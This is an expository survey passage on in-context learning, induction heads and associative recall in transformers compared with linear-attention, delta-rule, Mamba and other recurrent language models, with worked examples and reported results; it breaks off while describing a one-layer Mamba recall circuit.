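# In-Context Learning and Induction in State-Space and Recurrent Language Models

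## What in-context learning is and how recurrent models carry context

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text from the tokens before it. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions from what its prompt contains, with the weights unchanged. For example, after one mention of an unusual surname, a model gives that surname a much higher probability when its first syllable appears again. After a few English words with their French translations, a model can translate the next English word.

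The best-known explanations of in-context learning come from research on transformers, the architecture of most large language models. A transformer stores an entry for every token it has processed and uses all the entries at each step. Recurrent models instead store what they retain in a fixed-size array of numbers called the recurrent state. They include the older LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the newer linear attention and state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known. Recurrent models are appealing because a token at the end of a long document takes no more computation than one at the beginning, whereas in a transformer the computation per token grows with the length of the text.

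The definition of in-context learning does not specify an architecture, but *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that later formal accounts described it only for transformers. Recurrent models are therefore a test of those accounts, because an explanation of how sequence models in general learn from context should also apply to recurrent models.

### Two things with one name

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, a prompt with typically 10 to 100 solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. In this few-shot sense, the term refers to performing a task, such as translation, arithmetic or unscrambling a word, from examples in the prompt. Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and it rose more in larger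 models. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) note in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that models sometimes still perform accurately when the answers in the prompt are replaced with random ones, so the examples may do more to identify a familiar task than to teach an unfamiliar one.

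The other sense of in-context learning concerns prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The average loss at each position, taken over many documents, falls as the text goes on because later tokens have more context before them. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that this measure separated transformers from LSTMs, which are recurrent models. With the same training data and context length, LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context as well as transformers did, but predicted later ones less well.

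Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, summarized the falling curve as one number, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. In their trained transformers with more than one layer, this score was about −0.4 nats (a nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm). This means that the models gave the 500th token, on a geometric average, about one and a half times the probability they gave the 50th. The score does not change if a model improves equally at both positions.

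Lampinen and colleagues apply the loss-based sense broadly, arguing that any kind of sequence in which context non-trivially lowers later loss elicits some form of in-context learning. Few-shot learning is a narrow part of that range. Their minimal case is a network that receives a vector at the first step and has to reproduce it after a delay. If it succeeds with vectors that never occurred in training, it has picked up something new from its context, even if this hardly looks like learning. Working out what a pronoun refers to is a richer case. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, also define in-context learning by the loss, and argue for it from principles that don't refer to any architecture.

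The two senses are correlated, as Olsson and colleagues note, but one does not guarantee the other. Context can lower the loss just by revealing a document's language, subject and names, and a model may use all of that and still handle a list of worked examples badly. The distinction matters particularly for recurrent models, whose average loss can come close to a transformer's while they are markedly worse at retrieving a specific item.

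### The induction circuit in a transformer

A transformer's means of looking back is softmax attention. From the representation of each token i, learned matrices compute a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all of them vectors. The output at position t is a weighted sum of the values up to that point:

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, with wₜᵢ = exp(qₜᵀkᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜᵀkⱼ)

Both sums run over positions up to t. The term qₜᵀkᵢ is the dot product of the current query with an earlier key, and it is large when the two vectors match. The exponential increases the contrast between good and poor matches, and the division makes the weights add up to one. A unit that performs this operation is called an attention head. The model adds the head's output to the token's representation, so later layers can use both the token's identity and the information the head retrieved.

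An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In the sequence A 6 B 3 C 7 B, the next token is 3 if the pattern continues. Finding it takes two heads in successive layers, as *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail.

The head in the first layer is a previous-token head, which matches by position rather than content. The query at each position matches the key of the position just before it. At the fourth position, where the token is 3, the head retrieves B and adds a transformed copy of B to the representation of 3. The transformation keeps "preceded by B" distinct from "is B". In the same way, the head adds a transformed copy of A to the representation of 6 and a transformed copy of C to the representation of 7.

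The head in the second layer is the induction head. Its query encodes the current token, the final B. Its keys come from the marks that the first layer added rather than from the tokens themselves, so the best match is the fourth position, which is marked with B, and not the third, which contains B. The value at the fourth position encodes the token there, 3, so the head's output raises the probability of 3.

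Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain that one attention layer is not enough because, before the first layer acts, the token 3 and the final B share no information that a query could use to find a key. Bietti and colleagues compared one-layer and two-layer transformers on text generated from the letter statistics of Shakespeare. They modified the text so that certain trigger letters were always followed by the same output letter within a sequence, but that output letter changed between sequences. After an output letter's first occurrence, the two-layer transformer predicted it with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when the triggers varied too. The one-layer transformer reached around 55%. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) isolated the first layer's role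 by cutting the direct path from its heads to the output of a trained two-layer model. Accuracy dropped only from 99.99% to 99.98%, which shows that by the end of training the first layer contributed to the answer almost entirely through its effect on the second.

The word "induction", apart from any particular head, refers to the two-step procedure of linking each token to the one before it, then matching and copying. Even transformers can get the same result in more than one way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues found signs of another method, in which the earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The later head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. In the example above, the circuit would find B at position three and then read position four.

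Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads do much more than copy letters and digits. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the earlier match and raises that token's probability. They hypothesised that heads of this kind, matching similar tokens as well as identical ones, carry out most in-context learning in large transformers. Some heads that met the strict definition also did more abstract matching. One attended to the corresponding words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another, on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category.

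Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence for the hypothesis differently depending on model size. In small transformers made only of attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, as measured by the loss-based score. They called this strong causal evidence. For small models that also had feed-forward layers, they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium. For large models they had no removal experiments and relied mainly on correlation, such as the joint and abrupt appearance of induction heads and in-context learning during training. They noted that other circuits that combine heads across layers might form at the same moment and contribute to in-context learning. The 2022 study covered 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters, and no recurrent models. Researchers still use its hypothesis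 to frame questions about other architectures.

### How a recurrent layer stores and reads

The shortest way from a transformer to a recurrent model is to delete the softmax. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed that attention without it permits a different order of multiplication, which reduces the cost of a text of N tokens from the order of N² to the order of N. The layer no longer compares the current query with each stored key. It adds every key-value pair to a single matrix and applies the query to the matrix:

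Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Here Sₜ is the recurrent state after token t, and kₜ, vₜ and qₜ are the key, value and query of that token, as before. The product kₜvₜᵀ is an outer product: a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of the key times the b-th entry of the value. (The full method also passes queries and keys through a fixed function and may normalise the result. The simplified form suffices for following how the memory works.)

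Starting from an empty state and substituting each step into the next gives

oₜ = Σᵢ (qₜᵀkᵢ) vᵢ

with the sum again over all positions up to t. A linear attention layer thus also forms a weighted sum of past values, with weights that depend on how well the current query matches each past key. It never computes those weights one by one, though, and it could not, since the individual keys and values no longer exist once they have gone into the sum.

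In the example sequence, suppose that the layer has already tied each token to its predecessor, so that at the token 3 it writes the key of B with the value of 3. After C 7, the state is a sum of outer products that includes A with 6, B with 3 and C with 7 (and also 6 with B and 3 with C). When the final B arrives and the query equals the key of B, the read-out is the value of 3 times the squared length of B's key, plus every other value times the overlap between its key and B's. If the keys have length one and are mutually perpendicular, the overlaps are zero and the layer returns the value of 3 exactly. If each overlap is 0.1, the read-out also includes a tenth of every other value. Softmax attention suppresses this interference by exponentiating the match scores. Scores of 10 and 5 give a weight ratio of about 148 in softmax attention, but only 2 in linear attention.

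State size, the number of entries in the state, determines how much room a layer has to keep keys apart. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) train small baseline models in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. In these models, a layer of width 64 has four heads, each with a 16-by-16 state, for a total of 1,024 entries. A softmax layer of the same width stores 128 numbers per token (a key and a value), so its memory exceeds 1,024 numbers after eight tokens and keeps growing.

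Plain addition has another drawback: nothing ever leaves the state. Newer layers modify the old state before they write to it. Gated linear attention multiplies it by a forget gate αₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

Depending on the version, αₜ is either a single number per head or a separate number for each row of the state. Old entries fade exponentially. With a constant gate of 0.9, the pair B–3 keeps about 73% of its strength when the final B arrives three tokens later.

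The delta rule erases selectively. It is a state update that corrects the value stored under a key instead of adding to it:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix and βₜ is an input-dependent number that sets the size of the correction. Rearranged, the update adds βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ to the old state, where the bracket is the difference between the new value and the value the old state returns for that key. If βₜ = 1 and the key has length one, the updated state returns exactly vₜ for kₜ. If B 8 appears later in the example, plain linear attention would return a blend of 3 and 8 for B, while the delta rule would replace 3 with 8. DeltaNet is the standard layer with this rule, and Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate to it.

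Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced, comes from a different tradition, the state-space models. These are recurrent layers that update their state linearly at each token. For one channel of the input (one entry of the token's vector), Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, write the general form in essentially this way:

zₜ = Aₜzₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜzₜ + Dₜxₜ

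The input xₜ and output yₜ are single numbers, and zₜ is the channel's state, a vector. Aₜ sets how the old state carries over, Bₜ how the input enters the state, Cₜ how the layer reads the state, and Dₜ how much of the input goes straight to the output. In earlier state-space models these quantities were the same for every token. Mamba makes them depend on the input, mainly through a positive number Δₜ, the selection gate. In the usual simplified form, Aₜ = exp(ΔₜA) and Bₜ = Δₜbₜ, where A is a learned diagonal matrix with negative entries and bₜ is a vector computed from the current token. A large Δₜ makes the old state decay and writes the token strongly, while a Δₜ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

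The notation hides how close Mamba is to the other layers. Bₜ acts as the key, xₜ as the value and Cₜ as the query, and the state vectors of all channels side by side form a matrix like Sₜ. Unrolling each recurrence gives the weight with which a past token enters the current output:

| Layer | Memory after t tokens | Weight on the value of token i at read-out |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | t keys and t values | exp(qₜᵀkᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜᵀkⱼ) |
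| Linear attention | one matrix | qₜᵀkᵢ |
| With forget gate | one matrix | (αₜ ⋯ αᵢ₊₁) qₜᵀkᵢ |
| With delta rule | one matrix | βᵢ qₜᵀ(Mₜ ⋯ Mᵢ₊₁)kᵢ, where Mⱼ = I − βⱼkⱼkⱼᵀ |
| Mamba, per channel | one vector | Cₜ(Aₜ ⋯ Aᵢ₊₁)Bᵢ, plus Dₜ when i = t |

In every row, the output is a weighted sum over past tokens, and the weights depend on content. In the recurrent rows, unlike the softmax row, the weights need not be positive or sum to one. Except in plain linear attention, the weight on token i also depends on the tokens between i and the present.

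One more component is easy to overlook because it is so small. Mamba and many similar layers contain a short convolution, a filter that mixes each token with the few before it. In *Memory by Design* (2026), for instance, a layer modelled on Gated DeltaNet applies separate filters of length four to its queries, keys and values. For keys, such a filter replaces kₜ by

c₀⊙kₜ + c₁⊙kₜ₋₁ + c₂⊙kₜ₋₂ + c₃⊙kₜ₋₃

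where c₀ to c₃ are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If training puts all the weight on c₁ for the keys but on c₀ for the queries and values, the layer writes each token under the key of its predecessor and searches with the current token. The worked example above took exactly this link between B and 3 for granted.

### Associative recall

Researchers compare architectures on retrieval using associative recall, the task of returning the value paired with a key earlier in the prompt. In the classic synthetic version, the model reads a list of key-value pairs and then one of the keys again. After A 6 B 3 C 7 B, the right answer is 3, the token that followed the earlier B, so induction heads solve the task directly. The pairs change from one sequence to the next, so a model cannot store them in its weights.

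The classic form of the task was too easy. *Zoology* (Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with gated convolutions, which are related to recurrent layers and combine fixed filters over the text with multiplication by the input. Both kinds of model could solve the synthetic task, but the gated convolutions predicted real text less well. To locate the difference, the researchers singled out tokens that complete a two-token sequence already seen in the context and rare in the training data (at most 1,250 occurrences), such as "Rice" at the second mention of "Tim Rice". These made up 6.4% of the tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between the models. The heuristic detects only literal repetition, not looser kinds of recall, but the result shows that the synthetic task was missing something that matters in real text.

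Their remedy was multi-query associative recall (MQAR). At every position i in a sequence x₀, x₁, …, the model must check whether the same token occurred at an earlier position j and, if so, output xⱼ₊₁, the token that followed it. Given A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 and then the queries A, C, F, E and B, the correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The classic task had one query at a fixed position and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. MQAR has many queries at varying positions, and any pair may be queried, so the model must retain many pairs at once. Its vocabulary is usually 8,192 tokens, far more than the model's width, so the model cannot give every token its own perpendicular direction.

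The versions in use differ in how they assign tokens to keys and values. Lindqvist and Orvieto reserve half of the vocabulary for keys and half for values. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's description, any token can be a key or a value, and the model has to infer which from token order. Scores from the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Which parts need attention

The transformer account of induction consists of several claims, some of which depend on attention much more than others. The link between a token and its predecessor seems to depend on it least. Olsson and colleagues tested this in transformers with a "smeared key", which let each head mix the current token's key with the previous token's key in a learned proportion. One-layer transformers, which otherwise acquired little in-context learning, acquired it with this change. A smeared key is a convolution of length two,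 and Okpekpe and Orvieto found the same effect for recall, where a one-layer transformer fails at MQAR but solves it when given a simple convolution.

The case is less clear for matching and copying. Linear attention does both through the dot product of query and key, and Simran Arora and colleagues prove that attention without the softmax can solve MQAR in a number of layers that does not depend on the length of the text. But their construction represents tokens by vectors three times as long as the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Practical models use much shorter vectors, so keys overlap, and experiments are needed to determine how many associations a fixed-size state can hold.

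Keeping every past token available does seem to depend on attention. A transformer can work out what to look for after it has read everything, and the position-shifting route in GPT-2 depends on this. A recurrent layer has to form the pair when it writes the value, before any query arrives. Olsson and colleagues also claimed that induction appears abruptly in training and accounts for most of in-context learning, including few-shot tasks. Their claims were about transformers, and the existence of a recurrent layer that can copy does not settle whether they hold for recurrent models. The remaining questions are which of these parts recurrent language models acquire, through which components, and whether their wider in-context learning depends on them.

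## Why any good next-token predictor learns from its context

Earlier tokens in a text carry information about later ones, so a model of any architecture has to use them to predict text well. Riechers and colleagues formalize this argument by deriving, from the training loss alone, how low the loss can go at each position in the context.

### The loss at each position

Let the training sequences x₁, …, xₙ come from a source Q, a probability distribution over whole sequences. The model defines its own distribution p. By the chain rule of probability, the loss on a sequence is a sum with one term per position:

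−log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₜ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Call the average of the t-th term over sequences from the source cₜ. It splits into two parts:

cₜ = hₜ + gₜ

Here hₜ is the conditional entropy of the t-th token given the tokens before it, the uncertainty that remains even when the source's distribution is known exactly. The gap gₜ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source's next-token distribution and the model's. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions agree. Training can reduce gₜ but not hₜ, so the lowest possible loss at position t is hₜ. A model that matches the source's conditional probabilities everywhere reaches this minimum at every position.

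In-context learning, in the loss-based sense, then depends on how hₜ changes with t. A source is stationary if the probability of a pattern does not depend on where in the sequence it occurs. For such a source,

H(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) ≤ H(xₜ₊₁ | x₂, …, xₜ) = H(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The inequality holds because ignoring x₁ cannot reduce the average uncertainty. The equality holds because the joint probabilities of tokens in a stationary source stay the same when every position shifts by one. The left side is hₜ₊₁ and the right side is hₜ, so the minimum loss cannot rise with more context.

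The loss can stay level, however, as it does for tosses of a coin with a known bias, where context doesn't help predict the next toss. In a sequence of 0s and 1s that never contains two 1s in a row, but is otherwise random, the loss reaches its floor after a single token, because only the last token matters. A third source in the paper always puts an even number of 1s between one 0 and the next. If a sequence opens with 1s, the predictor cannot determine whether the count so far is even or odd until the first 0 appears. The probability that no 0 has appeared shrinks exponentially as the sequence grows, and the average loss approaches its floor at the same rate. Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers on sources like these, and the measured loss at each position converged to the calculated curve.

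Real documents are only roughly stationary. If every document began with the same licence notice, the opening tokens would be the easiest to predict, and even a perfect model's loss would rise once the notice ended. The argument therefore suggests that loss should fall over the course of a real document, but doesn't prove it.

### Sources with several components

Context helps most when the data mix several processes and each sequence comes from only one of them. Such a source is called non-ergodic, because the statistics of a single sequence, however long, differ from those of the whole dataset. Web text is like this, since one document may be a French recipe and the next an English novel. A trained model may have learned all the processes in its weights and still be unable to identify, at the start of a document, which one produced it.

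A pair of coins is enough to see the effect. One coin comes up heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and each sequence consists of tosses of one of them, chosen with equal probability. Before the first toss, a model that knows both coins perfectly can only give heads a probability of 50%. Its uncertainty is 1 bit (about 0.69 nats). If the first toss is heads, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the heads-heavy coin at 90%, and the probability of heads on the next toss is

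0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The uncertainty is now about 0.68 bits, and by symmetry it is the same after tails. The first two tosses agree 82% of the time, which lowers the uncertainty to 0.50 bits. In the other 18% they cancel out and the uncertainty returns to 1 bit. The average uncertainty is 0.59 bits after two tosses and 0.53 after three, and it tends to 0.47, the uncertainty of a toss when the coin is known. The uncertainty falls only on average, since it rises at the second toss when heads is followed by tails.

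To predict the coin, the model only needs to remember how many more heads than tails it has seen. If that number is m, the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin are 9ᵐ to 1, so any two histories with the same m lead to the same predictions, whatever the order of the tosses. The number m is a belief state, which *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines as a function of the history that is as informative about the future tokens as the full history. The definition covers all future tokens because two histories can lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. In the smallest belief state, the current state and the next token together determine the next state. An ideal predictor can therefore work like a recurrent network, provided its state has room for the belief state.

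A model's loss on one component also depends on which other components were in its training data. Riechers and colleagues calculated this effect for models trained on sets of coins with evenly spaced biases and then tested on a fair coin. The model starts with the right prediction, 50%, at the minimum loss of 1 bit. After one toss it gives more weight to a biased coin, and the loss rises. Their formula puts this loss at 1.02 bits for three coins with biases of 25%, 50% and 75%, and at 1.08 bits in the limit of many coins. Further tosses bring the loss back down. With a few coins, the excess loss eventually falls exponentially. With very many, learning is slower: the average loss over all coins after t tosses exceeds its limit by about 1/(2t) nats, so doubling the tosses halves the excess. Transformers trained on the coins followed these curves, though they needed a special token at the start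 of each sequence to fit the first few positions. The 1/t decline is a power law, and language models also show power-law declines on natural text.

### A transformer and a GRU on the same text

The argument implies that a recurrent network and a transformer will reach the same loss at each position if both learn the source. Riechers and colleagues tested this on a toy source with two components. Every sequence consists of filler words and occasional mentions of a "Mr.", whose surname is always Wonka in one component and always Dursley in the other. The first surname in a sequence is equally likely to be either, and it determines all the later ones. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer and a two-layer GRU (gated recurrent unit, an older recurrent network similar to the LSTM) with 16 numbers of state per layer. Both were trained on 100-token sequences for 1,000 steps.

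The two models ended with nearly the same loss at every position. The GRU's training curve also had the bump that Olsson and colleagues had linked to the formation of induction heads in transformers. So at least one recurrent network went through such a transition without any attention heads. Training experiments are needed to find out whether larger recurrent models go through similar transitions on richer data.

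The experiment is a weak test of induction, though. The same two surnames are used throughout training, so a network can store in its weights the rule that Wonka follows "Mr." once Wonka has appeared, and it needs to remember only one bit from the context. Even the transformer does not need an induction head, since it could use a head that copies any earlier surname and ignores the "Mr." before it. A source with new, random surnames in each sequence would force a model to link the name to the preceding word, or at least to copy a name it could not have learned in advance.

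Riechers and colleagues remark that "RNNs cannot implement induction heads" and conclude that the GRU must use another mechanism. The remark is true by definition if induction heads are attention heads, since the GRU has none and keeps no list of past tokens for a head to search. But some recurrent models, such as linear attention with a short convolution, can carry out induction, at least in principle.

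Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) compared the activations of different kinds of networks in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks on three random processes with known belief states, then fitted one linear map (plus a constant) from each network's activations to the belief states. In the transformers and LSTMs, similarities between pairs of mapped states matched the theoretical ones with an R² of at least 0.99. GRUs and plain recurrent networks learned essentially the same geometry, while untrained networks gave poor fits. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that attention builds this geometry in its own way. So different kinds of trained networks come to contain much the same summary of the past, by different routes.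 The fit doesn't establish that a network uses the summary to make its predictions, since a linear map can also pick out information that doesn't affect the output.

### The Bayesian account of few-shot prompts

The idea that a trained predictor behaves like a Bayesian reasoner predates the loss-by-position argument, and some early evidence for it came from recurrent networks. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found that recurrent networks trained across many tasks became almost indistinguishable from optimal Bayesian agents, and that the networks' states tracked summaries of the input similar to those the Bayesian agents used.

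Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the idea to few-shot prompts. In their account, each training document has a hidden concept, for instance that of a short biography, in which a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To continue a document well, the model must infer its concept. It can do the same with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". In symbols, with an integral if the concepts form a continuum,

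p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. As examples accumulate, the second factor concentrates on the concept that they share.

Such a prompt does not resemble the training documents, since a biography rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes optimal with enough examples, if each example provides more evidence about the concept than the unnatural jumps take away. Their theorem covers this mismatch, which the loss-by-position argument leaves out. But it assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly, that this distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models (processes that emit tokens while moving between hidden states), and that the prompt's concept is in the mixture.

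For their experiments, they generated about 10 million tokens from five such concepts and trained LSTMs as well as transformers. With prompts of 64 examples, each 10 tokens long, the results were:

| Vocabulary size | LSTM, 28 million parameters | Transformers, 29 to 115 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95.8% | 60.2% to 84.7% |
| 100 | 95.8% | 67.4% to 88.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 92.8% to 98.4% |

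The LSTM clearly leads at the two smaller vocabulary sizes, but at 150 its 95% interval overlaps with that of the best transformer. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. The task also requires little memory, since its belief state is a set of probabilities over five concepts and their hidden states. In the transformer tests, accuracy stopped improving with more examples when training used a single concept, and in-context learning failed on concepts that were not in the training data, so the models were selecting among concepts they had already learned.

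At vocabulary size 50, the LSTM had a slightly higher loss on held-out text than the 16-layer transformer (1.35 against 1.33), but its accuracy on the prompts was 11 percentage points higher. A model with lower average loss is therefore not necessarily better at few-shot tasks, even in the kind of artificial setting the theory was made for. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) has since extended the Bayesian account to large language models.

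### When a model cannot reach the minimum

Reaching the minimum training loss determines a model's predictions only for histories that the training source can produce. Riechers and colleagues point out that the model could do anything after other histories without affecting its training loss. After a "Mr. Weasley" in the toy text above, one network might repeat Weasley and another might return to Wonka. They expect induction heads to help transformers with such cases but leave open how recurrent networks would behave.

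The argument also assumes that training reaches the minimum. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) splits this assumption into two conditions: realizability, which means that some setting of the weights produces the optimal predictions, and convergence, which means that training finds it. Both can hold, at least approximately, for recurrent networks on fairly demanding sources. Genewein and colleagues used coins whose bias changed at unannounced moments, so a predictor had to consider both the current bias and when it had last changed. An LSTM matched the optimal Bayesian algorithm for this source on sequences of 256 tosses.

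On long natural texts, the recurrent models tested so far have fallen short of transformers. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on books. Two of the models combined Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers with attention restricted to the last 8,000 tokens, and both fell further behind a transformer with full attention as the context grew to 128,000 tokens. This comparison doesn't show whether the states were too small or the training failed to use them well. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) gives some support for the first explanation. It replaced the single state in Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet with a set of states that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and the loss fell across positions with less than 3% more parameters.

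Tandon and colleagues also built a model that updates some of its feed-forward layers by gradient descent as it reads. Those weights act as a large recurrent state, so the model fits only a loose definition of in-context learning, but it shows that a model can predict text well and still be poor at retrieval. Its loss was lower than the full-attention transformer's throughout the context, though only slightly towards the end. But it found a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens only 6% of the time, against 99% for the transformer. The Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet combinations scored 7%. An attention window of 8,000 tokens covers about 6% of such a text, so these models apparently found the passkey only when it was still inside the window.

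The belief state explains why the average loss can hide this. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, compared small models on tasks that require different things to be kept in memory. In the first, a sequence reveals a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols and never repeats an input, so the model can only rule out outputs that have already appeared. In the second, the sequence opens with a description of a new hidden Markov model, whose five states the network must then track. The third is associative recall with 256 possible keys and 256 possible values. (The paper gives the number of pairs as 16 in its description of the task and as 64 in one passage of the results.)

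| Task | What the model must keep | Transformer | Mamba | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, error in bits | which of 20 outputs have appeared | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Hidden Markov model, error in bits | the description and the odds of five states | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.411 |
| Associative recall, accuracy | every key with its value | 100% | 97.8% | 0.5% |

The errors are average differences between the model's uncertainty and the exact Bayesian value. The LSTM did as well as the others when it needed only 20 yes-or-no marks, but was close to chance when it had to return the value for a particular key. In the second task, it had to read new key-value pairs from every prompt. The hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues, on which it succeeded, stayed the same throughout training, so it could learn them in its weights.

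In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, Mamba answered nearly all queries correctly, though it needed two and a half times as many passes through the training data as the transformer. That result does not support a conclusion as strong as theirs, that state-space models fail at recall. Since Mamba has no attention heads, the result is also evidence against reading the remark about induction heads as a general limit on recurrent models. The LSTM's score alone does not prove that its state was too small, because 16 values with 256 possibilities each amount to only 128 bits. The LSTM may not have learned to store them.

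However, a fixed-size state can store only a limited number of pairs. After 1,000 tosses of the coins from the earlier example, a predictor needs only the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits to store. For recall, two lists of pairs that differ in a single value need different belief states, because that value might be queried later. A thousand keys, each with one of 256 possible values, therefore require at least 8,000 bits, and every further pair adds another 8. The best possible predictor retrieves every value, but a recurrent model cannot match it with any weights once the pairs exceed what its state can hold.

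## How small recurrent models link a key to its value

A recurrent layer has to pair a key with its value when it writes the value to its state. In the sequence A 6 B 3 C 7 B, the layer therefore needs information about the preceding B when it reads 3. A transformer gets this information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In Mamba, the short convolution can provide it just before the layer writes to its state. Researchers who have analyzed the internals of small trained models mostly find that it does, but they disagree on whether Mamba could link keys to values without the convolution.

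### A recall circuit in one layer

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out by hand how one Mamba layer could solve MQAR, then compared trained models with the result. Their simplified layer has no selection gate, no decay, no nonlinear functions and no gate on its output. It amounts to linear attention preceded by a convolution of length two. At each token, the layer goes through four steps:

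1. An input projection makes two copies of the current token's vector xₜ.
2. The convolution delays the first copy by one step and leaves the second alone, so the layer now has xₜ₋₁ and xₜ side by side.
3. The layer adds the current token to the state under the key of the previous token.
4. The layer reads the state with the current token as the query.

In the notation used for linear attention, the key is xₜ₋₁, while the value and the query are both xₜ:

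Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₁xₜᵀ, yₜ = Sₜᵀxₜ = Σᵢ (xᵢ₋₁ᵀxₜ) xᵢ

In the actual construction, the layer stores both tokens as the value and the output projection discards the earlier one, so the result is the same. The key comes from the delayed copy and the query from the other, so a token's query matches the position just after its earlier occurrence.

The circuit is easiest to follow with one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Take a vocabulary of six tokens in the order A, B, C, 3, 6, 7. Then B is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and 3 is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if they stand for the same token and 0 if they don't. The outer product of B and 3 is a matrix with a single 1, in row B and column 3. After the three pairs A 6 B 3 C 7, the state is:

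| Key | A | B | C | 3 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is empty because nothing has followed 7 yet. When the final B arrives, the layer writes B into that row. It then multiplies the state by the query, which picks out row B. That row is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the vector for 3. The state also records that B followed 6 and that C followed 3. No query will use these entries, but the simple circuit cannot leave them out.

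With one-hot vectors, the circuit always returns the right value if each key occurs only once among the pairs. But it is impractically large, since a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens would need a state with 67 million entries. Koren and colleagues therefore replace the one-hot vectors with nearly perpendicular vectors that have far fewer entries. They prove that the same circuit then returns the right value with high probability from a much smaller state. The size needed depends on the number of pairs and only weakly on the vocabulary.

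### The circuit in trained models

A trained model could implement this circuit with different weights. For example, one matrix could rotate the internal vectors and the next could undo the rotation, leaving the model's computation unchanged. Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied successive weight matrices together, which cancels such rotations and leaves two net matrices. One compares what the layer stored at an earlier position with what it has at the query, and the other turns the stored material into an output.

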